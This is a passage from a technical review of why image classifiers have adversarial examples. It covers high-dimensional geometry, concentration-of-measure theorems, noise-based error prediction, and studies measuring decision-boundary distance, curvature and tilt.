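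Bennette and colleagues judge the results by dividing the number of errors found by the number expected from the classifier's own confidence. For 50 answers given with 90% confidence, the expected number is 5, so finding 10 errors would give a ratio of 2. They tested the method on three small datasets, using training data they had deliberately skewed to make the classifiers unreliable. In each run, the method chose 50 of 250 inputs for labelling.

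On sentences about films, the ratio was close to 1 because the classifier was hardly overconfident, so the search had little to find. The competing methods all scored below 1. On speech sounds, the ratio was close to 2. On yeast proteins, every method scored above 1, and this method scored highest. It did not always find the most errors in total, so its advantage is in finding errors that one would not expect from the classifier's confidence.

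The three datasets had ten, six and two features, and Bennette and colleagues expect the copy to be less accurate with many more. Their method found errors quickly at first, but its rate later stayed the same or fell. One competing method, which learns from the errors it has already found, started slowly on speech sounds but eventually also reached a ratio of 2. The researchers suggest using the adversarial search to find the first few errors and then giving these to the competing method.

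## Why a small error rate can put an error close to almost every input

Gradient, label-only and transfer attacks all work because almost every input is close to an error. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a single block of errors was far from most inputs, but with hundreds of dimensions, such a block can be close to almost every input.

### Most of a sphere is near its equator

On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator. A point on the equator is 78 degrees of arc from the nearest edge of the cap.

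On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1. They average 1/500, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.045 in size. The height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly all of the surface has a height close to zero. In n dimensions, the height roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Since 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, the cap that holds 1% of the surface now starts at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10, which is only six degrees from the equator. In the 150,000 dimensions of a typical ImageNet input, the cap would start at 0.006.

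The same is true of a cap around any other point, so most of the surface lies near any equator we choose. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set holds a sizable share of the probability, almost all the rest is close to it. If a classifier on the 500-dimensional sphere is wrong only inside one such cap, it's right 99% of the time, yet the average point is about 0.10 from an error.

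### Two spheres and 20 million correct answers

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) turned this geometry into a classification task. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors.

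They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step. The search therefore stays on the data manifold, the thin part of the input space where real data lie, and every point it finds keeps its true label. It still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, although other researchers had suggested that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

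The results depended heavily on the number of dimensions. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same kind of network on two-dimensional data, it made no errors. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the trained networks reached a point where the search found no errors, though some may have existed. With 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

For this task, the researchers proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. If a classifier has an error rate of μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of:

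Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

A share μ of a normal distribution lies more than Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) standard deviations above its mean. For n = 500, the formula gives about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for an error rate of 1 in 10 million. The proof relies on a 1977 result that, among all sets covering a given share of the sphere, a cap has the greatest average distance from points on the sphere. Any other arrangement of the errors therefore puts them at least as close on average.

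The limit is also hard to raise. Roughly doubling the distance, from 0.10 to 0.21, requires reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Real networks could have done much worse than this limit, because it describes the best possible arrangement of errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three types on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the limit. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed much the same curve as a far simpler one. On this task, then, the distance depends mainly on the error rate and hardly at all on the network. Most errors are also close to a correctly classified point, so a defender cannot find a property that only adversarial examples have.

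### Mostly wrong inside, almost always right

The simplest of the three types, a quadratic network, shows how a classifier can be this accurate and still have errors nearby. In suitable coordinates, it computes:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

The classifier labels a point "outer" if the sum is above 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients are between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. An inner point can lie on one axis, in which case the sum is that axis's coefficient.

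Suppose half of the coefficients are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1, so that every one is wrong. A random inner point spreads its length over all the coordinates, so its sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.8. A random outer point has a sum of about 1.35. The classifier gets both points right, and it would misclassify a random point only if the point's sum were about ten standard deviations from the average. But an attacker can move an inner point so that more of its length lies along the axes with a coefficient of 1.1. The sum reaches 1 once those axes hold five sixths of the squared length instead of half, which takes a move of only 0.36.

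Trained networks behave similarly. Gilmer and colleagues describe a quadratic network, trained on a million points, with 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰. Another of their networks has 394 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹. These estimates use a normal approximation, which is unreliable so far from the average, but random testing would clearly never find such rare errors.

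With an unlimited supply of training points, the quadratic network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and made no errors. Errors are therefore not inevitable on this task, and the limit applies only to classifiers that make some. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say the study shows that adversarial examples exist here even for an optimal classifier, which contradicts this result. Training can also introduce errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started from a quadratic network with no errors, further training lowered its average loss but raised its worst loss, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

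A network can be too small to classify every point correctly and still appear to make no errors. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with half the hidden units it needed had estimated error rates of 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

### Noisy copies of a photograph

Noisy copies of a photograph lie near a sphere centered on the original, even though photographs in general don't lie on a sphere. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to each of n pixel values, the total length of the noise is almost always close to σ√n, which is the sphere's radius. Ford and colleagues used this to predict how far an image is from its nearest error, based on how often the classifier gets noisy copies of the image wrong.

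They start with a flat decision boundary at a distance d from the image. A noisy copy crosses it only if the noise in that one direction exceeds d. The noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of σ, however many dimensions there are. If a share μ of the copies cross the boundary, then:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. In three dimensions, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, so an error at 0.23 would not be surprising. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the same noise has a typical length of 5.54. A classifier that gets 99% of these noisy copies right therefore has an error about 24 times closer to the original than a typical copy is.

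Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then used PGD to look for the nearest error, up to a distance of 1. For most images, the distance they found was close to the formula's prediction. They concluded that the errors are about as close as we'd expect from the noise results, and that we don't need any strange property of the boundary to explain them. PGD can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so some of the nearest errors may be closer than the formula predicts.

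The formula was less accurate in some cases. It was least accurate for a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

It can also be well off for a single image. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189. But when the attack could choose any wrong label, it found an "indri" at 0.024, about ten times closer than the prediction. In a CIFAR-10 example, the search found a "frog" error at 0.159, while the formula gives about 0.11 for the stated share of 0.21%. (The paper gives the prediction as 0.081, which doesn't match that share.)

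On MNIST, the link between noise and nearby errors did not hold. The network that Mądry and others trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel handled noise worse than an ordinary network. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. With random black and white specks, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. The defended network seems to have learned to push each pixel towards black or white. This removes small changes but makes its response far from linear, so the formula's assumption of linearity fails.

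### A limit for noisy images

The formula is exact for clean images only if the boundary is flat. For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, gives a bound that holds for any classifier. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary puts the errors as far away as this bound allows. At a 1% error rate, at least half of the copies are within 2.33σ of an error, and at least 99% are within 4.65σ.

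Ford and colleagues found that all five networks they tested were close to this limit. For the CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, noisy images were farther from errors mainly because the network made fewer mistakes on them. Moving the nearest errors more than 5 away would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵, even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6). On an ImageNet photograph, changes shorter than 5 are almost invisible.

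This limit doesn't prove that clean photographs have errors nearby, because a classifier's boundary could in principle bend away from every clean image while passing close to the noisy ones. The measurements on clean images suggest that most networks don't have such a boundary, but they don't prove it.

If noise errors and nearby errors belong to the same error set, training against one kind should help with the other. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on PGD examples and two trained on noisy images. They measured the accuracy of all four on a standard collection of corrupted images.

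| Corruption | Ordinary | PGD training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 | Noise training, σ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% | 81.2% |
| Most severe fog | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Most severe loss of contrast | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% | 18.0% |

PGD training made the network much more robust to noise, even though it had trained on small changes found by search, not random ones. Noise training also made networks more robust to small searched changes, though less so than PGD training did. Both kinds of training made networks much worse at classifying images with fog or low contrast, so the link between robustness to searched changes and robustness to corruption holds for noise but not for every corruption.

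Training on noisy images doesn't remove the errors either. A network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

Testing a defence on noisy images can also help show that it has failed. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that had only hidden the gradient, including random resizing and padding, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. This test is easy to run because it needs no attack, but the MNIST network would have failed it despite being robust to the small changes it was trained on.

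### Why random noise finds so little

Ford and colleagues predicted nearby errors from mistakes in noise, yet in the 2013 experiments, noise longer than the searched changes caused almost no mistakes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, worked out how much noise it takes. They assume a flat boundary at a distance ε from the image and choose random changes from a ball of radius δ around it. The probability that one such change crosses the boundary is at most:

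½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

The exponent grows with the number of dimensions, so the probability falls extremely fast as dimensions are added. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is below 10⁻¹⁹¹ when the noise is twice as long as the shortest successful change, and still only about 1 in 10 million when the noise is ten times as long. The noise has to be about 24 times as long before 1% of the copies cross the boundary, as in Ford and colleagues' example. The two studies therefore agree about flat boundaries, and noise reveals nearby errors only when it is very strong. An attacker with the gradient can instead move the input directly toward the nearest error.

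For the experiment, Sutton and colleagues first looked for errors with a gradient attack. For each image where the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the shortest successful attack. On the three smaller datasets, each network had to tell only two classes apart, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Test images | Values per image | Gradient attack succeeds | Noise up to 2× succeeds | Noise up to 5× succeeds | Noise up to 10× succeeds |
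|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

The noise columns include only images on which the gradient attack had already succeeded, and an image counts if at least one of the 2,000 random changes fooled the network. Noise up to twice as long as the shortest successful change fooled the network on almost no images. Noise ten times as long as that change fooled it on only 2.5% of the ImageNet photographs.

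These results support the general argument, but they don't fit a flat boundary closely. With a flat boundary, 2,000 random changes at ten times the length should fool the network on about 1 CIFAR-10 image in 5,000 at most, but they fooled it on 41%. The gradient attack may have missed the nearest errors. If those were 37% closer than the ones it found, a flat boundary would produce about the observed rate. On Fashion-MNIST, which has only 784 dimensions, a flat boundary should lead to at least one error on nearly every image, but 43% of them had none. The boundary probably curves away from many of those images.

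Sutton and colleagues also found an exception, in which two classes fill the two halves of a ball and touch along their flat faces. As the number of dimensions grows, typical points get closer to the boundary at the same rate as the noise in the direction across it shrinks, so random changes keep causing errors however many dimensions there are. If a fixed gap separates the two halves, noise large enough to cross it becomes rarer as dimensions are added. The gap therefore protects inputs from random noise, but it also makes the errors hard to find by random testing.

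They argue that this makes it inefficient to detect or certify robustness using random noise, as defences such as randomized smoothing do. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, noise training did not make attacks significantly harder and caused a large drop in accuracy, whereas Ford and colleagues reported a moderate gain in robustness. The two groups used different networks and tasks, which may explain the difference.

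### Theorems about any classifier

The limit for the two spheres applies to one artificial task. Other researchers have proved that nearby adversarial examples must exist under much broader conditions. Their theorems use different assumptions about the data and different definitions of a successful attack.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use the error-region definition, under which the classifier must be wrong about the new input. They need two premises:

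- **The data are concentrated.** Whenever a set of inputs holds at least half of the probability, nearly all the rest must be close to it. Mathematicians measure this by the largest share of the probability that can be farther than ε from any such set. For points spread evenly over a high-dimensional cube, this share is at most e^(−πε²).
- **The classifier makes some mistakes.** Its error rate can be small, but it must be above zero.

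Because an error set of 1% holds less than half of the probability, the proof widens it in two stages, first until it includes half of all inputs and then until it includes nearly all of them. In the noisy image example, widening the set by 2.33σ covered half of the images, and widening it by 4.65σ in total covered 99%. As the number of dimensions grows, the change needed per pixel shrinks towards zero.

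The existence of an error doesn't mean that an attacker can find it in a reasonable time. For data with independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks that find such errors in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, don't need the classifier to make any mistakes, because they count any change in its answer as a success. Their inputs come from a cube in which every coordinate is between 0 and 1. Each class must be spread out, so that its probability density never exceeds some number U, and the classifier must give the label in question to less than half of the cube. Then an input from that class is either misclassified already or can get a different answer after a change of length ε, with a probability of at least:

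1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Suppose each of ten classes is spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, so U = 10. A change of length 1 then succeeds for at least 93% of inputs, whatever the number of dimensions. In an image with 3,072 values, a change of that length alters each value by less than five of the 256 grey levels on average.

This result is more informative about the data than about errors. For a perfect classifier, it means only that inputs from different classes are very close together, so nobody could build a robust classifier for them. Photographs from different classes usually aren't that close together.

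In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume instead that every image comes from a smooth generative model, a function that turns a short list of random numbers into an image without sudden jumps. If the random numbers are normally distributed, concentration of measure applies to them. With two equally likely answers, for example, at least 68% of the lists are within a distance of 1 of a list that leads to the other answer. Because the function is smooth, a small change to the list makes only a limited change to the image, and the size of that limit depends on the generative model.

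Fawzi and colleagues also prove that some of these changes transfer well between classifiers with low error rates. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the theorem also covers perfect classifiers. These make no errors, so the theorem cannot rely on the error-region definition.

### Whether photographs meet the premises

Human labeling is a problem for any claim that these theorems apply to photographs. If photographs were as concentrated as Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody assume, anyone with an error rate above zero would mislabel almost any photograph they get right after some invisible change to it. But a person who cannot see a change will normally give the same answer, and that answer will still be correct because the true label has not changed. So either photographs are not that concentrated, or the distances the assumption implies are large enough to see.

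Ford and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't assume anything about how photographs are distributed. They predict nearby errors for a classifier that makes mistakes on noisy images, and networks are much worse than people at recognising such images.

Gilmer and colleagues found a more direct counterexample in MNIST. They asked how far from its errors a classifier could keep the average digit if it were wrong on 1% of digits. The digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so they placed all the errors at the far end of the direction with the most variation. This put the average digit 6.59 from the nearest error. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. They estimated an average distance of 5.0 for Mądry and others' network, even though its error rate was 1.4%. So no theorem that uses only the error rate can explain why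 the ordinary network's errors are so close. On the sphere, the data vary equally in all directions, so choosing a particular direction for the errors would not put them farther away.

This counterexample shows what the data allow, using a set of errors that no training method has produced. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned the same idea into a general method for estimating the concentration of a dataset. They used it to estimate the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with a given error rate could reach, which they call intrinsic robustness. In most of the settings they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best networks of 2019 were far below this limit. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, refined the estimates by using error sets with a flat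 boundary. Concentration may still set some limit on robustness, but it cannot explain most of the errors that attackers found in those networks.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects to the idea that most points are near a boundary. Most points spread throughout a high-dimensional region are near a boundary, but natural images might all be near the centre, far from any boundary. The theorems would then not explain why attackers can so easily change a classifier's answer.

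### Classes confined to tiny regions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approach the question from the other end and ask what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. Using the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the new answer with the original true label, they prove that at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. (They call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing because it is the opposite of the spread-out data that the other theorems need. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" instead.)

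A ball with a radius of 1 in 3,072 dimensions shows why the region must be so small. An input is safe from changes of up to 0.1 only if everything within 0.1 of it gets the same label. If the whole ball gets one label, and we also require safe inputs to be at least 0.1 from its surface, the safe inputs fill a smaller ball with a radius of 0.9, which has only about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the volume. If photographs of cats were spread evenly over the larger ball, almost none would be safe, but they could all be safe if they were confined to the smaller one.

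Real photographs seem to be confined in this way. For each class, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the smallest box that could hold all the images when lined up with the class's main directions of variation. For 96-by-96-pixel photographs of vegetable seeds, the average box had a volume of about e^(−2.91n), where n is 27,648. Increasing the resolution from 32 by 32 pixels to 96 by 96 made the classes more localized in all three datasets.

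This makes Shafahi and colleagues' limit useless for such images. A class confined to so small a volume has an enormous density, and so an enormous U. The formula would guarantee adversarial examples only for average changes of about 0.96 per pixel value, nearly the full range from black to white. The attacks in the same study needed changes of roughly 0.001 to 0.01.

The measured volumes are probably too small, because the researchers had only 300 original photographs of each kind of seed. They made 100 altered versions of each photograph to get enough images, and they don't claim that these represent the true class. But the volumes would have to be wrong by an extraordinary amount for the limit to be useful.

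A robust classifier may not exist even when each class is confined to a small region, because two such regions could lie right next to each other. Pal, Sulam and Vidal also give a sufficient condition, which requires the classes to be well separated, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally impossible to check for real images.

### The same pictures with more pixels

Theory couldn't settle whether adding dimensions makes attacks easier, so in 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this in practice. Earlier comparisons had often used different datasets for different image sizes, or enlarged MNIST digits by repeating each pixel. They started with large photographs and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the content stayed the same. The three tasks were recognising vegetable seeds, recognising dishes of food, and identifying which of ten image generators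 had made a picture.

The researchers trained 192 networks, using four architectures with and without defences. For each network, they looked for the average change per pixel value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. They then compared the most robust network at each size. The table converts their results into grey levels and the total length of the change.

| Task | Average change, 64 pixels a side | Average change, 400 pixels a side | Total length, 64 | Total length, 400 |
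|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 grey levels | 1.7 grey levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 grey levels | 1.9 grey levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 2.2 grey levels | 0.4 grey levels | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks on the larger images needed much smaller changes per pixel. The researchers conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of dimensions grows, which is true if we judge a change by how visible it is. The last figure for image generators is so small that saving the image in an ordinary file, which rounds pixel values to whole grey levels, would erase much of the change.

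However, the total length of the change needed to reach an error was greater in the larger images. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest. If the total length had stayed the same, as in Shafahi and colleagues' formula, the change per pixel would have fallen to about a sixth of its value in the smallest images. It fell to between a fifth and two fifths, so extra pixels helped the attacker, but less than the formula predicts. For some undefended networks, the total length did fall, such as from about 0.29 to 0.16 for ResNet-50 on the image-generator task.

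Forcing a particular wrong label took surprisingly little extra change to the input. For the seed images, the average change was about twice as large as for any wrong label at 64 pixels a side, and one and a half times as large at 400. The researchers prove that the extra change should disappear as dimensions are added, provided that every label covers at least some fixed share of the cube and no class is too dense. Their measurements suggest that real classes are too dense. On the image-generator task, the relative increase was also slightly larger at 400 pixels than at 64.

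Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks. All 192 classifiers were neural networks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more pixels from how networks use them.

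## The shape of the decision boundary near ordinary inputs

The error rate alone cannot explain why an ordinary MNIST network's errors are so close to the digits it gets right. Researchers have therefore measured how the decision boundary bends near ordinary inputs and how it lies relative to the data.

### Curvature and random changes

The curvature of a circle is one divided by its radius, so a circle of radius 10 has a curvature of 0.1, and a straight line has a curvature of zero. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. A drinking straw, for example, is curved around its circumference but flat along its length. The decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 dimensions, one fewer than the input space, so it has 3,071 principal curvatures, whose average is the mean curvature. Here, positive curvature means the boundary bends towards the input, as a sphere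 centred on the input would, and negative curvature means it bends away.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and others found in 2018 experiments that the decision boundary near data points is flat in almost all directions, according to *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026). *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2016 Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had looked for the nearest errors within random subspaces.

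A few curved directions are enough to change how easily random noise causes an error. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image. A random change of length t typically moves the image t/√3072, or about 0.018t, towards that point or away from it, and the rest of the movement is sideways. If the boundary is flat, t has to be about 5.5 for the change to cross it, 55 times the shortest distance.

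If the boundary has a mean curvature of c, moving sideways by t brings the boundary closer by about ct²/2. With c = 0.01, the image crosses the boundary when 0.018t = 0.1 − 0.005t², at t = 3.0, so the random change is only 30 times as long as the shortest change that causes an error. With c = −0.01, the boundary bends away, and a typical random change never reaches it. The nearest error is 0.1 away in both cases, as it is when the boundary is flat.

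A mean curvature of 0.01 is very small. A boundary with a curvature of 1 in 31 directions and 0 in the other 3,040 would have this mean curvature. The calculation assumes that the boundary keeps bending at the same rate far from the image, which real boundaries may not do.

### Fifty directions to an error

Paiton and colleagues measured how far away the boundary is in many directions at once. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two copies of the network ResNet-50. One had ordinary training and the other had trained on adversarial examples. For each image, they ran a greedy search:

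1. Find the shortest change that produces any wrong label and leaves a valid image.
2. Find the shortest such change at right angles to the first.
3. Keep going, with each new change at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.

The search found 50 directions for every image. The table shows how many images had an error within a given l2 distance along the first direction and along the tenth. (The figures come from dividing the accuracies in the paper by each network's accuracy on clean images.)

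| Distance | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

A change of 0.25 alters each value of a CIFAR-10 image by about one grey level. For most images, the ordinary network therefore makes errors after changes this small in at least ten perpendicular directions.

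A single flat boundary could not produce errors in 50 directions that are all at right angles to one another. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and any change at right angles to that path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong labels, so nine flat boundaries could account for at most nine of the directions. The boundary must therefore bend, unless the search often missed the exact perpendicular and later directions could still point partly along it.

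Paiton and colleagues then mixed these directions in random proportions, 100 times for each subspace, and located the boundary along each resulting line. As they added dimensions, the average distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly, mostly over the first few dimensions. For one test image, the average distance in its 50-dimensional subspace was only 0.093.

These results count against the 2013 conjecture that errors lie in isolated pockets. If each of the 50 searches had found a separate pocket, most random mixtures of the directions would have missed them all. Paiton and colleagues found some images where the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either of them, but such images were less common.

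As with any attack, the distances found are upper bounds on the true distance to the boundary. This doesn't weaken the case against pockets, since a better search would find a closer point on the boundary.

The averages also leave out many directions, which is a more serious limitation. Paiton and colleagues counted a boundary point only if it was a valid image, with every pixel in range. In some subspaces, this left as few as 40% of the random directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is probably farthest away in the missing directions, so the true averages may be higher.

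The problem was worse on MNIST, where most pixels are fully black or white. In six-dimensional subspaces, the ordinary network's boundary was outside the valid range 90% of the time. The search also found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. The case against pockets is therefore stronger for CIFAR-10.

Paiton and colleagues also object to the estimate by Tramèr and colleagues, who found about 44 perpendicular directions that led to an error on MNIST. That method clipped pixel values to the valid range after choosing the directions, which changes the angles between them. When Paiton and colleagues repeated it on 100 digits, no two directions were still exactly perpendicular. This makes the count unreliable, though nearly perpendicular directions would still be largely separate.

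### What adversarial training does to the boundary

Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther away, as the table shows. (The paper's abstract says the distances shrink, which seems to be a slip.) It also made the changes easier to see. People could notice them from about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

Some of these larger changes may also alter the true label. A horse altered by a distance of 1.2 was still clearly a horse, but a ship altered by 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, so it may not belong in the error set.

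Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature in networks trained with a smooth activation function, because the usual kind produces a boundary made of flat pieces. They examined boundary points in ten directions from each of 50 images, and every point they examined had both positive and negative curvatures. The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images. It was also more curved in the subspaces found by the search than in random ones.

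In the ordinary network, the mean curvature near test images tended to be negative. By the earlier arithmetic, this makes errors even harder to find with random noise than a flat boundary would, but doesn't change the shortest distance to the boundary. This fits the Fashion-MNIST results of Sutton and colleagues, in which noise caused fewer errors than expected from a flat boundary.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images. Paiton and colleagues conclude that networks with more curved boundaries tend to be more vulnerable, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and others had found. But flatness alone does not protect an image. The two-pixel classifier has a perfectly flat boundary, yet it misclassifies an input only 0.1 from the image (0.5, 0.5).

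The training method mattered far more than the architecture. After ordinary training, the much larger WideResNet-70-16 had distances and curvatures similar to ResNet-50's, although the WideResNet curvature results come from only ten images. Adversarial training also increased the variety of wrong labels near most classes in both architectures, though less in the larger network.

Some earlier curvature measurements are disputed. Paiton and colleagues tested published formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, every curvature should be 0.1, but a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had an average error of about 150,000. Another group's formula, which differs only in that it scales the gradient to length 1 at one step, had an average error of 0.01. That error would result if one of ten values were wrongly zero and the rest were correct.

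If Moosavi-Dezfooli and others scaled their gradients in practice, their results were nearly right, and an extra zero among 3,072 values would hardly affect the conclusion that most directions are flat. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier results may be correct, but say this is hard to verify without a full derivation.

### How much boundary there is

Burfitt and colleagues measured the area of the boundary instead of its shape. The area is too hard to calculate directly in a high-dimensional space, so they estimated it from the volume of the region within ε of the boundary, which is about 2ε times the area when ε is small. To estimate that volume, they chose 100,000 random points and used the fast gradient sign method to count how many were within ε of the boundary. The count is a lower bound, because the attack can fail to find the boundary even when it is that close.

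They did this around the training images, usually up to 0.2 per pixel away, and around points where the boundary crosses the straight line between two images of different classes. To get networks of varying quality, they varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each setting on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Convolutional networks had the least decision boundary near the training images when the dropout rate was at or just below the one that gave the best test accuracy. The amount of boundary between classes generally increased with dropout. Fully connected networks followed no single pattern, and the results varied with the dataset and even the training algorithm.

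These results concern accuracy on ordinary images, and Burfitt and colleagues did not test whether networks with less boundary area are more robust. Total area is also a poor guide to how far the boundary lies from a typical image, because a boundary crumpled near a few images could have the same area as a smooth one that passes close to all of them.

(The paper also argues that l-infinity distances can stand in for l2 distances because the ratio between them is almost constant in high dimensions. It gives this ratio as about 0.8, but an l2 distance can't be shorter than the l-infinity distance to the same boundary. The correct ratio is √n times as large, or about 44 for CIFAR-10. It is still nearly constant, so the argument holds.)

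### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, propose that the decision boundary can separate the classes correctly and still lie very close to the data. Suppose the input space is a sheet of paper and the data manifold is a horizontal line on it, with crosses along the left half and circles along the right. A vertical boundary through the middle separates the two classes and is far from most of the points. If we rotate this boundary around its midpoint until it almost lies along the horizontal line, it still separates the classes perfectly, but every cross and circle is now only a short vertical step from the other side.

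Let x₁ be the horizontal position in this drawing and x₂ the vertical one, and let the classifier compute z = x₁ + kx₂ and answer "circle" when z is above zero. All the data have x₂ = 0, so k doesn't affect how the classifier labels them. But k does affect how close they are to the boundary. The distance from a circle at (1, 0) to the boundary is 1 when k = 0, and 1/√101, or about 0.1, when k = 10. The classifier makes no mistakes on the data in either case, so a test set would not reveal the difference.

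Training can tilt the boundary this way when it fits the data too closely. Suppose one unusual circle is at (−0.1, 0.02). The vertical boundary misclassifies it, but any k above 5 classifies it correctly. Setting k = 6 corrects this one mistake but reduces the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary from 1 to 0.16. A penalty on large weights discourages this tilt.

Tanay and Griffin found the same effect in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Adversarial examples were weakest with a strong penalty, when the boundary was close to the one that assigns each digit to the class with the nearest average image. A very weak penalty tilted the boundary and made the adversarial examples strong. This agrees with the 2013 experiments, in which the linear classifier with an extreme penalty had the errors farthest from ordinary inputs.

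They also describe a task with no adversarial examples, even though its images have 10,000 pixels. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and give every pixel on the right the same weight. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and people would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

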